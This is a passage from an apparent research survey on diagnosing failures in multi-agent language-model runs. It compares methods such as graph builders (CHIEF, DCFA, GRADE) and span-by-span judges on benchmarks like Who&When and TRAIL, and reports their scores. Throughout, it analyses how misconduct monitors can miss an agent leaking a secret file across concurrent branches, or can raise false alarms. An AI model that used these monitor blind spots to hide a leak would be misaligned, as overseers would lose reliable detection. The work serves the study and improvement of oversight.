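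Zheng and colleagues also found that small models often represent the faulty step internally but don't name it. They trained a probe to score each step and took the step with the highest score. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the fault in 47.62% of the algorithm-generated runs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14.29%. The probe never has to write a step number, so part of the gap may again come from the model's difficulty naming the step. However, the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it could have learned where in a run faults usually occur.

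### How much the builder has already decided

The structured log involves no judgement, because a program makes the groups by a fixed rule. The influence graph does involve judgement, because the builder must decide what went wrong before it can draw an edge tied to the failure. Another model call has therefore begun the diagnosis before the reader sees the graph, which breaks the condition that a builder shouldn't judge where the fault lies.

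One of the printed adaptive graphs covers a task in which agents had to count physics papers available in PostScript format. Their script looked for the letters "ps" in each paper's web address, which doesn't indicate the format, and returned zero. One edge has a note that identifies this mistake and the step that made it, and the note on its effect describes the method as flawed. A reader that trusts these notes has little left to work out. The adaptive builder also has a tool that can flag a node as an anchor for the critical step if the node's output failed its instructions but was used anyway.

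The exploring reader's behaviour fits this concern. With Sonnet 4, the first log step the reader opened was also its final answer in 61.3% of runs. Bakish and colleagues take this to mean that the graph leads the reader to the relevant evidence, and they note that the reader opened several steps in 86.5% of runs and relied on the graph alone in only 1.6%. The same figures would arise if the reader were mostly confirming what the builder had already found. In that case, the diagnosis may still be correct, and having two models check each other may be a good way to find faults. But the improvement would come from the extra analysis, and a written diagnosis attached to the flat transcript might help as much.

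The experiment also didn't test a reader that could explore the raw log with tools. Opus 5's score rose from 63 correct runs to 69 when it could explore the adaptive graph instead of reading it in one prompt, and the same tools might have helped it with the raw log. Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that building and checking the graph uses more tokens than reading the log, and recommend the method where a reliable diagnosis justifies the extra tokens. A test that gave both methods the same number of tokens would let the flat-log reader make several attempts and combine them.

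The larger difficulty for a monitor is that it doesn't know whether anything went wrong. If a run has no fault, a builder with these instructions should draw no such edges, but it might instead invent a fault and pass it on to the reader. Who&When contains only failed runs, so tests on it can't measure false alarms. The All-at-Once prompt, as Ma and colleagues reproduce it, tells the model to choose an agent even when none has made an obvious mistake, so a monitor with that instruction would accuse an agent on every run.

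### The longer runs

Short runs give a graph little chance to save the reader work. The adaptive graphs average 9.5 nodes, slightly more than the number of steps in the logs they describe. The hand-crafted runs are a better test of whether structure helps a model find its way through a long record, but Bakish and colleagues tested only the complete system on them:

| Method on the hand-crafted runs | Step accuracy | Agent accuracy |
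|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once, Opus 5 | 22.41% | 50.00% |
| Step-by-Step, Opus 5 | 25.86% | 58.62% |
| Adaptive graph, Opus 5 | 29.31% | 63.79% |
| Adaptive graph, Sonnet 4 | 29.31% | 53.45% |
| Adaptive graph, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.14% | 55.17% |
| Adaptive graph, DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.14% | 60.34% |

Step-by-Step shows the model one more step at a time and stops when it reports an error. With Opus 5, the adaptive graph was right in 17 of the 58 runs, Step-by-Step in 15 and All-at-Once in 13. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. CHIEF, the graph-building system in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), matched the best step accuracy here with DeepSeek V3.2 and had higher agent accuracy, at 72.41%. Zheng and colleagues got 35.71% with Opus 5 and no graph, but on only 28 runs, which were shorter on average.

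Counting near misses as correct doesn't settle the question either. On the algorithm-generated runs, Opus 5 picked a step within three of the marked fault 84% of the time with the explored adaptive graph, compared with 80% with either the structured log or the influence graph. But in a nine-step run, allowing three steps of error in either direction can make seven of the nine steps count as correct.

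### One agent at a time

Who&When contains no concurrent runs, because *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* defines a run as having exactly one agent act at each step. The log's order is thus the order in which things happened. Ma and colleagues also left out logs from agents that ran asynchronously. In all of these experiments, then, the flat transcript adds no false order for a graph to remove. If a graph's main advantage is that it leaves unrelated events unordered, these experiments would not show it.

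The representations would also need changes to suit concurrent agents. The events of the running example, sorted by time, are p0, a1 (A reads the secret file), b1, a2 and b2 (B sends the email). No agent has two events in a row, so the grouping program would produce five groups of one event each. If the log instead listed each agent's events together, the program would produce three groups, so the structured log would depend on which linear extension the software recorded.

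The links between neighbouring groups would cause a worse problem, because they follow time order and would connect a1 to b1, b1 to a2 and a2 to b2. A reader that followed these links back from the email would reach the secret file, even though B received nothing from A.

An adaptive builder could draw A and B as separate branches. But the critic requires a single final node, and this run ends in two places, A's summary and B's email. The builder would have to connect both to one final node, even if no later step used them.

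The builder would also have to know what each agent had seen. Who&When records what the agents produced but not the inputs they received, and Bakish and colleagues expect their builder to do better with those inputs. When agents take turns in one conversation, a builder can often assume that each agent saw the earlier messages. With concurrent agents, that assumption would lead the builder to wrongly treat B as having seen the contents of A's file.

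## Systems that reconstruct a dependency graph from a log

Most logs record what each agent produced but not what it had seen, so a program that builds a dependency graph from a log has to infer some of the links. Fixed rules can find many of them. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a system that draws three kinds of edge:

- Sequential edges join consecutive actions by the same agent.
- Communication edges join the sending of a message to its receipt.
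- Data edges join an action that produced some data to an action that used it. The program finds them by tracking references to variables.

Sequential and communication edges match Lamport's definition of "happened before". If the planner's start instruction counts as a message, these two edge types produce exactly the four correct edges in the running example, with none between A and B.

Data edges are harder to find. In the variant where B reads A's summary, the program would need to treat the file name as a variable. Agents also pass information in ordinary language. In the museum run from the previous section, the Searcher reports 1912 and the Calculator subtracts 1912 from 2025, so a search for matching numbers would find the link. The search would miss the link if the Searcher had written "two years before the First World War", and it could find a false link if another agent mentioned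 1912 for an unrelated reason.

Other systems use a language model to find the links. A model can recognise a paraphrase, but it can also miss a link or report one that doesn't exist.

### How CHIEF builds and searches its graph

CHIEF, the system in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, uses a language model at every stage:

1. The model divides the log into subtasks, using worked solutions to two similar tasks as a guide. In the museum run, steps 0 to 2 might be "find the year" and steps 3 and 4 "work out the age".
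2. For each agent in each subtask, it summarises what the agent observed, thought and did, and what resulted.
3. It draws edges at three levels. Subtask edges join each subtask to the next, and agent edges join agents within a subtask. Both carry notes that pair a possible mistake upstream with the symptom it would cause downstream. Step edges record data that one step produced and another used, such as the year 1912.
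4. It writes a set of checks for each subtask, called a virtual oracle. The checks give the subtask's goal, its preconditions, the evidence to verify and the criteria for success.
5. It works backwards through the subtasks and marks those whose results fail the checks. Within them it looks for suspect agents, and then for suspect steps.
6. It screens the suspects and names one agent and one step.

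The screening has four parts. If an earlier step explains a suspect's error, the model searches further back, and otherwise it attributes the error to the suspect. When agents are stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner kept repeating a failed instruction, or to the agent carrying out the work if the planner changed its approach and the work still failed. It traces wrong data back to the step that first corrupted it. It discounts mistakes that a later step corrected. In the museum run, the Calculator's error comes from the year it received, so the model should attribute the error to the Searcher.

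CHIEF's developers call this counterfactual attribution, but nothing is run again. The model only judges what would have happened.

CHIEF's model reads the flat log alongside the graph. All seven of the system's printed prompts include the whole conversation, and a single prompt covers all three levels of the search. Seven copies of the log should use at least seven times as many tokens as reading it once, but reported usage is only about three times as high. Caching or merged calls might explain the difference.

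### CHIEF's scores and ablations

CHIEF's developers tested it on Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs from the previous section, mainly with DeepSeek V3.2. They compared it with several other methods, including:

- All-at-Once, the benchmark's original single-prompt method.
- ECHO, which condenses the log into several levels of detail and combines several analyses by vote, but builds no causal graph.
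- *GraphTracer* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned on artificial failures made with the help of dependency graphs.

Here "answer" means that the method received the correct answer to the task. The main figure is step accuracy, with agent accuracy in brackets:

| Method | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Algorithm-generated, answer | Hand-crafted, no answer | Hand-crafted, answer |
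|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 15.87% (59.52%) | 13.49% (61.11%) | 5.17% (48.28%) | 5.17% (50.00%) |
| ECHO | 27.20% (67.20%) | 28.80% (68.80%) | 26.80% (67.90%) | 28.10% (68.40%) |
| GraphTracer | 44.35% (67.42%) | 49.97% (76.64%) | 27.97% (69.74%) | 28.63% (74.91%) |
| CHIEF | 45.60% (68.80%) | 52.00% (76.80%) | 29.31% (72.41%) | 29.31% (77.59%) |

A monitor doesn't have the correct answer, so the columns for results without it are more relevant here. On the algorithm-generated runs, CHIEF's step accuracy is far above ECHO's but only about a point above GraphTracer's, a difference of one or two runs. On the hand-crafted runs, ECHO, which doesn't use a causal graph, comes within 2.5 points of CHIEF. The developers also copied some of the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the comparisons can reflect differences between models as well as methods.

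The ablations, in which the developers removed parts of the system, all used the correct answer:

| Version | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 13.49% (61.11%) | 5.17% (50.00%) |
| Graph only | 24.60% (66.66%) | 18.96% (37.93%) |
| Graph and checks | 34.12% (61.11%) | 22.41% (51.72%) |
| Graph and screening | 26.98% (65.07%) | 22.41% (50.00%) |
| Complete system | 52.00% (76.80%) | 29.31% (77.59%) |

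With the graph alone, the model found the right step in 14 more algorithm-generated runs and 8 more hand-crafted runs than All-at-Once did. But it named the right agent in 22 hand-crafted runs, compared with 29 for All-at-Once. CHIEF's developers think so much structure overloads a model that has no guidance on how to use it.

Some of the gain in step-level accuracy may come from numbering, because CHIEF's graph refers to steps by number. In Ma and colleagues' test, numbering alone brought GPT-4o's accuracy to about 40% with the answer available, compared with 24.60% for CHIEF's graph alone, although the models differ.

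Every version except All-at-Once includes the graph. The ablations show that the checks and the screening help a model that already has a graph, and that they help most together. They don't show how much the graph contributes to the complete system. Measuring that would require applying the same checks and screening to a numbered flat transcript. The transcript version should also get the worked solutions that CHIEF retrieves, since All-at-Once doesn't get them.

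### A rerun with a stronger model

Bakish and colleagues ran CHIEF's released code with Opus 5. The table compares its step accuracy with the developers' own figures and with All-at-Once:

| Method and model | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Algorithm-generated, answer | Hand-crafted, no answer | Hand-crafted, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, DeepSeek V3.2, developers' figures | 45.60% | 52.00% | 29.31% | 29.31% |
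| CHIEF, Opus 5, rerun | 45.24% | 44.44% | 18.97% | 27.59% |
| All-at-Once, Opus 5 | 46.40% | 44.00% | 22.41% | 18.97% |

Without the answer, CHIEF was right in one fewer algorithm-generated run and two fewer hand-crafted runs than plain reading. These differences are too small to show that CHIEF is worse, but they give no evidence that it helps Opus 5. With the answer, CHIEF found five more faults in the hand-crafted runs, but a monitor couldn't count on having the answer.

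The most likely explanation is that Opus 5 can already do most of what CHIEF does for a weaker model. On the algorithm-generated runs, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45.24% from Bakish and colleagues' structured log alone, almost the same as CHIEF's developers report for their complete system with that model. If most of CHIEF's advantage over All-at-Once comes from making the steps easier to identify, Opus 5 would gain little from it.

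CHIEF's prompts may also suit DeepSeek better. CHIEF's developers acknowledge that they didn't adapt the prompts to each model. With the answer available, CHIEF's step accuracy on the algorithm-generated runs ranged from 32.53% with Qwen3-235B to 52.00% with DeepSeek V3.2. A fixed series of prompts can also limit a strong model's performance, because a badly chosen subtask or check affects every later stage.

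The way the answer was removed could also affect the results. All seven printed prompts include a line for the answer, so testing CHIEF without it requires changing each prompt. On the hand-crafted runs, CHIEF found 16 faults with the answer and 11 without it in the rerun, but 17 either way in its developers' tests.

Bakish and colleagues were also presenting a competing method, so they had more reason to adapt their own prompts to Opus 5 than to adapt CHIEF's. CHIEF's developers had the opposite incentive when they tested rival methods. A rerun by a third group, with the same model and a numbered transcript as the baseline, would be more convincing than either set of results.

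### Other ways to infer edges

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, set a stricter test for each edge. First, a language model lists suspicious steps. It then draws an edge from step p to step q only if it judges that all three conditions hold:

- p comes before q in the log.
- q would not have happened without p.
- p is enough to make q plausibly happen.

The last condition would probably remove edges that a misconduct monitor needs. In the shared-file run, B could not have read the summary if A hadn't written it, but A's writing the file didn't make B open it. A model that applied the rule strictly would therefore drop the edge, and the graph would no longer show how the secret reached the email. The second condition can also remove real influences. If two agents report the same wrong figure to a third, neither report is necessary, because the other would have led to the same mistake.

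After the model has named a likely fault, DCFA checks the steps around it in the graph. A model writes a corrected version of the whole log. For each step i, DCFA combines the corrected steps up to i with the original steps after it, and a model predicts the outcome. The score S(i) measures how similar that outcome is to the correct answer, and the credit for correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

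DCFA follows the edges in both directions while the credit is positive, and then a model chooses among the visited steps. Calculating S requires the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't have. In a concurrent run, the formula would also depend on the linear extension in the log. Moving B's step ahead of A's changes which corrections come before each step, which can change the credit each receives.

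Averaged over six models, DCFA's step accuracy was 44.79% on the algorithm-generated runs and 20.69% on the hand-crafted ones. Without the local search it was 42.86% and 17.24%, so the search let DCFA find the right step in about two more runs in each set. It also raised the average time per run from 32 seconds to 300. This ablation removed only the search and kept the graph. Without the search, DCFA still beat Wang and colleagues' version of ECHO by 10.58 points on the shorter, algorithm-generated runs, but by only 0.57 points on the longer, hand-crafted ones. The graph could account for some of the 10.58-point gain, but so could the list of suspicious steps that the model makes first.

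It is hard to tell how much of GraphTracer's advantage comes from its graphs and how much from its training. *GraphTracer* reports that the model beat much larger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and attributes this to its graphs. But GraphTracer had also been fine-tuned to find faults, which could explain the result too. AgenTracer is a closer comparison because it is also fine-tuned and is the same size. In the figures that CHIEF's developers quote for the algorithm-generated runs, GraphTracer's step accuracy is about 7 points higher than AgenTracer's, whether or not the models are given the task's answer. The two models were trained on different data with different methods, so even this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

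FALAT, by Rafi and colleagues (2026), also follows dependencies between steps to search for the fault. Bakish and colleagues group it with CHIEF because both systems predefine the kinds of node or edge a graph can have, whereas their own builder chooses its nodes and edges for each run.

### Keeping execution and dependency apart

None of these systems gives the reader a simple way to distinguish an edge that the software recorded from one that a model guessed. *GRADE* (2026) proposes a graph that does, with two layers over the same steps. The execution layer gives the order of the steps, which any trace already contains. The dependency layer shows what each step used, which takes more work to establish. Each dependency edge has a grade showing how it is known. *GRADE* shows that, under stated conditions, six published kinds of agent graph are partial views of this one.

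Keeping execution order separate from dependencies would suit a monitor of concurrent agents. In the running example, the execution layer could record the observed order (a1, b1, a2, b2) while the dependency layer left A's events unconnected to B's. The grades would help with the shared-file run, where the edge from A's reading the secret to its writing the summary follows from A's own history, but the edge from the summary to B might rest only on a matching file name. A monitor could treat the route as no more certain than its weakest edge and check the file's contents before flagging an agent.

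Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, tested a ranking method based only on *GRADE*'s execution features. They compared it with their own method, a small model trained on labelled failures that ranks steps by their wording and builds no graph. Their data included the 126 algorithm-generated runs from Who&When and 218 failed runs from TraceElephant, a newer benchmark. The table shows how often each method ranked the faulty step first:

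| Method | Who&When | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.90% | 8.72% |
| *GRADE*'s execution features | 21.11% | 8.72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without training on the task | 18.25% | 23.85% |
| *RecordRoute* | 37.46% | 27.06% |

On TraceElephant, the execution features did no better than chance. The trained ranker and an ordinary language model both did much better with the wording of the steps. Duan and colleagues didn't use *GRADE*'s dependency edges, so the test didn't evaluate them.

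For the graph methods in the same study, Duan and colleagues assumed that each step depended on everything before it, instead of finding the actual dependencies. The graph's edges therefore contained only the order of the log. One of the methods ranks steps by "blast share", apparently the share of the run that a step could have affected. Under the assumption, the first step can affect the most and the last step the least, so the method ranked the steps in log order. Its scores match those of a baseline that always picks the first step.

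### Recording what each step saw

A more complete log would remove much of the need to infer edges. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Of these, 176 come from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, the two systems used in Who&When, and 44 come from a single-agent coding system. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark records the input the agent received for each action, along with its output and its exchanges with tools. It also includes the environments needed to run the systems again.

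With these records, an evaluator could measure the value of extra information separately from the value of a format. One comparison would give the monitor a numbered flat transcript in both conditions but include the inputs in only one, so any gain would come from the added information. A second would include the inputs in both conditions, once in a flat transcript and once as a graph that a program built from them, so any gain would come from the format. A further condition could use a graph that a model inferred from the outputs alone, to test how well inference makes up for the missing inputs.

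On TraceElephant, Duan and colleagues' ranker used the outputs and linked tool results, cut to 800 characters per step, so we can't answer this question from their results.

Including the inputs could also make the transcript much longer. The multi-agent runs that *ReCast* uses from TraceElephant average about 25 steps. If each agent saw every earlier output and the transcript printed each input in full, those 25 outputs would appear 325 times, making the transcript 13 times as long. A graph or table can store each output once and list which steps received it. The format may therefore matter more when the log is complete than when it omits the inputs.

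Recording each agent's inputs during concurrent runs would remove most of the guesswork in building the graph. In the original example, B's input before the email would contain nothing from A, whereas in the shared-file variant it would contain the summary.

### Wrong edges

CHIEF's developers warn that invented edges can carry through to the final diagnosis, but they don't report how often their system invents them. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues scored their graphs against a reference. Bakish and colleagues say they had no reference graphs, so they relied on an automated critic and on the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Li and colleagues did compare inferred dependencies with true ones, but they inferred the dependencies from many transcripts that they had generated from known graphs.

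Diagnostic accuracy is a weak test of whether the reconstructed edges are correct, because a monitor that also has the whole transcript can ignore a wrong edge or find the right step despite it.

Different builders produce different graphs of the same runs. With DCFA, the average number of edges for a hand-crafted run ranged from 46 with DeepSeek-R1-32B to 69 with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Wang and colleagues treat a count far from the average as a sign of poor quality, but the average could be wrong. Bakish and colleagues' simpler builder produced about 2.5 edges beyond those needed to join neighbouring nodes, and their adaptive builder produced about 5.

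In one hand-crafted run, the agents had to name the character missing from a line of code. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator carried on at step 9, and an assistant made up the missing details at step 12. The graph that Gemini 2.5 Pro built led it to select step 9 as the fault, while GPT-5's graph led it to select step 12, the labelled fault. DCFA's local search then changed Gemini's answer to step 12. At least one of the graphs was misleading, but scoring only the final answers would count both as successes.

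DCFA's graphs may also add little to the transcript if their edges mostly follow the order of the steps, which the log already shows. On the algorithm-generated runs, the graphs average 8.95 edges for 8.7 steps, while a plain chain from each step to the next would average 7.7. Wang and colleagues say that most steps link only to neighbouring ones or to ones with related content.

A missing edge tends to shift blame to a step after the one that caused the error. If the builder overlooks the link between the Searcher's 1912 and the Calculator's sum, the Calculator gets the blame under CHIEF's first screening rule, because no earlier step explains its wrong result. A false edge can lead the system to blame an earlier agent whose work was fine.

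The longer a route is, the more likely a graph builder is to miss at least one of its edges, much as a longer series of look-ups in an event table is more likely to include a failure. If a builder finds 95% of the true edges and its misses are independent, it would recover every edge of a ten-edge route only about 60% of the time.

Concurrency also gives a builder more chances to add a false link. For example, suppose two agents have ten events each and never communicate. A's first event is reading a secret, and B's last is sending an email. If their events alternate in the log, A's event comes first in about half of the 100 pairs across the two agents. An edge between the events in any of those pairs would connect the secret to the email. If the builder had an independent 1% chance of wrongly linking each pair, it would create a false path from the secret to the email about 40% of the time.

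CHIEF would have more basic trouble with such a log, because it assumes that one agent acts at a time and requires subtasks to be unbroken stretches that don't overlap. When the steps of A and B alternate, CHIEF can't put each agent's work in its own subtask. If the log instead listed all of A's work before B's, CHIEF's instructions would call for a causal edge from the first subtask to the second, although neither subtask depended on the other.

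Its screening is also designed for failed tasks. The model must answer the final prompt with the one mistake that led to the wrong result, so the prompt doesn't allow for a run in which nothing went wrong. The rule that discounts corrected mistakes makes sense for explaining a wrong answer. But under that rule, an agent that leaks a file and then finishes its task correctly has returned to a valid state, even though the file remains leaked.

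TraceElephant could provide the missing reference, at least for agents that take turns. A program could use the recorded inputs to list which earlier outputs each step received. An evaluator could then hide the inputs, have CHIEF or DCFA build a graph from the outputs, and count the edges where the later step's input contained nothing from the earlier step. This count wouldn't show which of the received outputs an agent relied on, so people would still need to label some of the remaining edges by hand.

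## Experiments with span trees from tracing tools

A tracing tool avoids some of this guesswork by recording which operation started which as the agents run, but the resulting tree still omits what passed between branches. In tests on such traces, a monitor can identify the right span much more often when it judges spans one at a time than when it reads the whole trace at once, though it is less clear that the tree is the reason.

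### TRAIL

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, published the benchmark that most of these tests use. It contains 148 OpenTelemetry traces, in which annotators with experience of debugging marked 841 errors. The traces come from two older sets of tasks:

- GAIA asks research questions. A manager agent plans the work and delegates web searches to a search agent.
- SWE-bench asks for fixes to bugs in public code. A single agent does all the work.

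For each error, the annotators gave the span's identifier, a category and the evidence. The categories include formatting mistakes, invented facts and departures from the task. A trace has nearly six errors on average, whereas Who&When marks one decisive step per run.

The first judges received the list of categories and the trace's raw JSON in a single prompt. They had to list every error with its span identifier (such as 9a55a664a0a9a9d8). The GAIA traces averaged about 287,000 tokens and the SWE-bench traces about 617,000, so three of the eight models couldn't take the SWE-bench traces. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the span and the category right 18.3% of the time on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. Accuracy tended to fall as traces got longer. Both the models and the methods have since changed, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

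### Judging one span at a time

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best published scores on TRAIL. The system, built at the company Deepchecks, works in two directions.

A language model scores each model call and tool call from 1 to 5, working up from the bottom of the span tree. For a model call, it checks whether the output followed instructions and whether the reasoning was sound. For a tool call, it checks whether the call achieved its purpose. The model gives a written reason for each score. A span fails if any of its scores is below a threshold, and a parent span also fails if any of its children fails. One check can use several model calls and include context from neighbouring spans.

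The system works from the top down, looking at everything beneath an agent's span. It judges whether the agent kept to its plan, covered the goal with its tools, avoided wasted calls and gave a complete answer. Another model call then maps the findings to TRAIL's categories.

In one GAIA trace, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video but made them up. The annotators marked four errors. The bottom-up checks found a malformed tool call and the invented figures. The top-down checks missed the malformed call but found the invented figures, irrelevant searches and repeated failing calls.

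Madvil and colleagues report three measures. Localization accuracy is the share of flagged spans that the annotators had also marked. Joint accuracy requires the right category as well. Category F1 compares the kinds of error reported with the kinds marked. The table also includes Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, who rewrote the span tree as a numbered outline and analysed it in several stages:

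| Method | GAIA: category F1 | GAIA: localization | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: category F1 | SWE-bench: localization | SWE-bench: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 0.389 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.148 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| Kartik and colleagues | 0.309 | 65.7% | 23.9% | 0.232 | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 0.434 | 29.2% | 14.6% | 0.504 | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 0.547 | 82.3% | 61.6% | 0.698 | 86.0% | 63.8% |

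With the same model, judging each span separately instead of the whole trace at once multiplied localization accuracy by 2.8 on GAIA and by 12 on SWE-bench, but raised category F1 by only 26% and 38%. The whole-trace version was also scored on an easier set of traces, because its scores excluded the 6.0% of GAIA traces and 22.6% of SWE-bench traces that were too long for it.

The ratios look larger partly because the baseline is low. About 39% of the GAIA spans and 19% of the SWE-bench spans contain an error, according to TRAIL's rough published counts, so a judge that flagged spans at random would have beaten GPT-5.4's whole-trace localization on both sets. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a category F1 of 0.410 on SWE-bench but matched no spans.

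One explanation is that the whole-trace judges noticed real errors but gave the wrong identifiers for them. A judge that sees one span at a time never has to write an identifier, because the software tracks which span it is showing. Some of the gain may therefore resemble what Ma and colleagues gained by numbering the steps in Who&When. Another explanation is that the judges guessed common categories. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of TRAIL's errors, so a judge can do fairly well on category F1 without finding any particular error.

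Comparisons between the papers are less reliable than the comparison within one model. In Madvil and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 25.9% localization on GAIA, less than half of what Deshpande and colleagues reported for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably because the set-up or scoring differed.

### The tree or the extra calls?

The span-by-span system differs from the whole-trace judge in at least four ways besides its use of the tree: it makes many more model calls, each call has a short input, each call has specific criteria, and the software keeps track of the identifiers. Madvil and colleagues report no ablation that removes any of these differences, and don't say how many calls the system makes. They conclude that the evaluation method, not the model's ability, is the bottleneck. Their results support that conclusion but don't show which part of the method matters.

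Much of the system could run without a tree. A program could send each event in a flat list to the judge separately and apply the same criteria. The tree helps with choosing neighbouring spans and collecting everything an agent did, though an event table with an agent column could do much of that too.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, instead divided the work by question, using separate judges to assess matters such as whether the plan was good, whether the agent followed it and whether each tool call was valid. On 59 held-out GAIA traces from TRAIL, these judges together located 241 of 281 marked errors (85.8%), compared with 138 (49.1%) for a single judge, even when it was given a description of the agents.

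Multiple judges can therefore help a great deal without a separate call for every span. The specialised judges also had worked examples from other TRAIL traces, so the extra calls may not explain the whole gain. Jia and colleagues' 85.8% is not comparable with Madvil and colleagues' 82.3%, because the first is the share of marked errors that the judges found, which doesn't penalise false alarms, and the second is the share of flagged spans that were right, which doesn't penalise misses.

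Kartik and colleagues' results also suggest that showing a model the hierarchy isn't enough. Their outline preserved the tree, but localization was only 25.0% on SWE-bench. Their system also used a different model, planned each stage of the analysis and drew on memories of earlier traces, so the effect of the outline alone is unknown. *CodeTracer* (2026) turns the logs of coding agents into hierarchical traces. It likewise reports better localization with fewer tokens than prompting with raw logs, but its best F1 score was 48%.

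A fairer test would divide a flat transcript and a tree into the same number of pieces. *TreeAgent* (2026) describes a design close to this for long hierarchical data, though not for agent traces. It compares a flat reader and a tree reader that use the same model and the same procedure for updating a memory as they read. The flat reader receives consecutive sections of up to 5,000 tokens. The tree reader receives sections that follow the data's structure, along with the path to each section and up to four short passages from earlier ones. Its sections can be longer, up to 9,999 tokens, so the design doesn't completely isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

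### Reading with notes

*Trees, not logs* (2025) is a short report by the company Atla on its own method. Atla's evaluator goes through the trace, notes any errors at each model call, and then gives a verdict with those notes in view. On Tau Bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, the share of failed runs it recognised was about 17 percentage points higher than when the same model read the whole trace at once.

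The report omits the model's name, the number of runs and how often each method flagged a successful run. The last omission matters because a monitor can recognise more failures by flagging more runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a judge on runs from the same benchmark, and the judge labelled 99% of them failures. It would have recognised nearly every failed run, but its verdicts were almost useless for telling failed runs from successful ones.

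Tau Bench also has only one agent, so its traces have few separate branches of work. The evaluator could probably have stopped and taken notes just as well while reading a flat transcript. Atla adds a second, backward pass that removes flags that in hindsight are unimportant or repeated. Across seven datasets, this pass reduced redundant flags by about 19% on average.

In a concurrent run, the evaluator's notes could bring back the false order that a tree is meant to avoid. Suppose the evaluator reads agent A's branch first and notes that A opened a secret file. It then judges agent B's email with that note in view, although B received nothing from A. If it reads B's branch first, it judges the email without the note. Keeping separate notes for each branch would prevent this, but the evaluator would then need another way to notice when information did pass between the agents.

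### Storing repeated history once

Raw traces are long partly because they contain repeated text. Each time an agent calls its model, it sends the whole conversation so far, so a tracing tool that records the input to every call stores the early messages repeatedly. If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each of its ten calls adds 1,000 tokens, the recorded inputs total 75,000 tokens, of which only 12,000 are distinct.

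Atla avoids the repetition by storing the conversation as a prefix tree. Inputs that begin with the same text share one branch until they differ. For two agents with different instructions, the result is two separate trees:

```
A's instructions
  request from the planner
    call 1: read the file
      result, then call 2: write the summary

B's instructions
  request from the planner
    call 1: find the contact
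      result, then call 2: send the email
```

An evaluator that follows the tree can also use less computation, because many model providers let a new prompt reuse the work done for an earlier one that began with the same text. Atla warns that this reuse fails if an agent's instructions or tool definitions change during the run.

The token saving is a good reason to keep raw spans out of a prompt, but a weak reason to prefer a tree to a flat transcript, because a normal transcript already lists each message once. Jia and colleagues made their traces fit by keeping only each agent's instructions and new messages. A whole-trace judge with that shorter input would be a better baseline than one that reads hundreds of thousands of tokens of JSON.

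The prefix tree adds a record of what each agent's model had received at each call. A transcript that lists every message once loses this information unless it also names the recipients.

### Errors that no single span contains

Judging spans separately may suit the original running example. The judge that reads B's email sees B's work but not A's secret file, so little in its input would trigger a false alarm.

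The same separation is a problem in the shared-file variant. Agent A was allowed to open the merger plan and write a summary, and B was allowed to read a file and send an email. Each span could pass on its own, and if none fails, Madvil and colleagues' bottom-up rule passes the whole run. A check of everything B did might catch the leak if the trace includes the summary's text. If it includes only the file name, the monitor has to see both branches by judging the planner's span with everything beneath it, and that input is almost as long as the whole trace.

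The bottom-up rule can also flag too much. If each harmless span has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly failed, a run of 200 such spans would fail about 87% of the time. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in TRAIL, where annotators marked errors in 44 traces but still rated those runs 3.5 or higher out of 5. One run had a perfect overall score and a single marked error, a missing formatting tag. Madvil and colleagues suggest weighting errors by severity and by their effect on the outcome. Their system can also apply other rules, such as failing a parent only when enough of its children fail.

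TRAIL can't show how often a monitor would flag an error-free run, because annotators found errors in all but four of the 148 traces. Its labels are also inconsistent about which span contains an error. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two, although the model made the same mistake each time. If a system flagged both spans in every step, half of its flags would be marked wrong.

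### Faults injected into multi-agent systems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, avoided uncertain labels by injecting the faults. They ran five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that writes books, on a small Qwen model. The traces include spans for work that one agent delegates to another. They ran each application on five inputs, once normally and once with each of ten kinds of fault, which gave 25 clean traces and 250 faulty ones. They removed every marker of the injected fault before asking a model to diagnose it.

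Five models read each trace and ranked the possible faults, with "no fault" among the options. The table gives the results for the largest two. For the faults, it counts the traces out of 25 in which the right answer was among the model's first three. For clean runs, it counts those the model recognised as clean:

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
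| Tool failure | A tool returned an error | 25 | 24 |
| Delegation timeout | Another agent took longer than its time limit | 20 | 23 |
| Slow tool | A tool's reply came about 15 seconds late | 9 | 11 |
| Slow delegation | Another agent's reply came about 15 seconds late | 13 | 7 |
| Loop | An agent repeated the same tool call | 6 | 2 |
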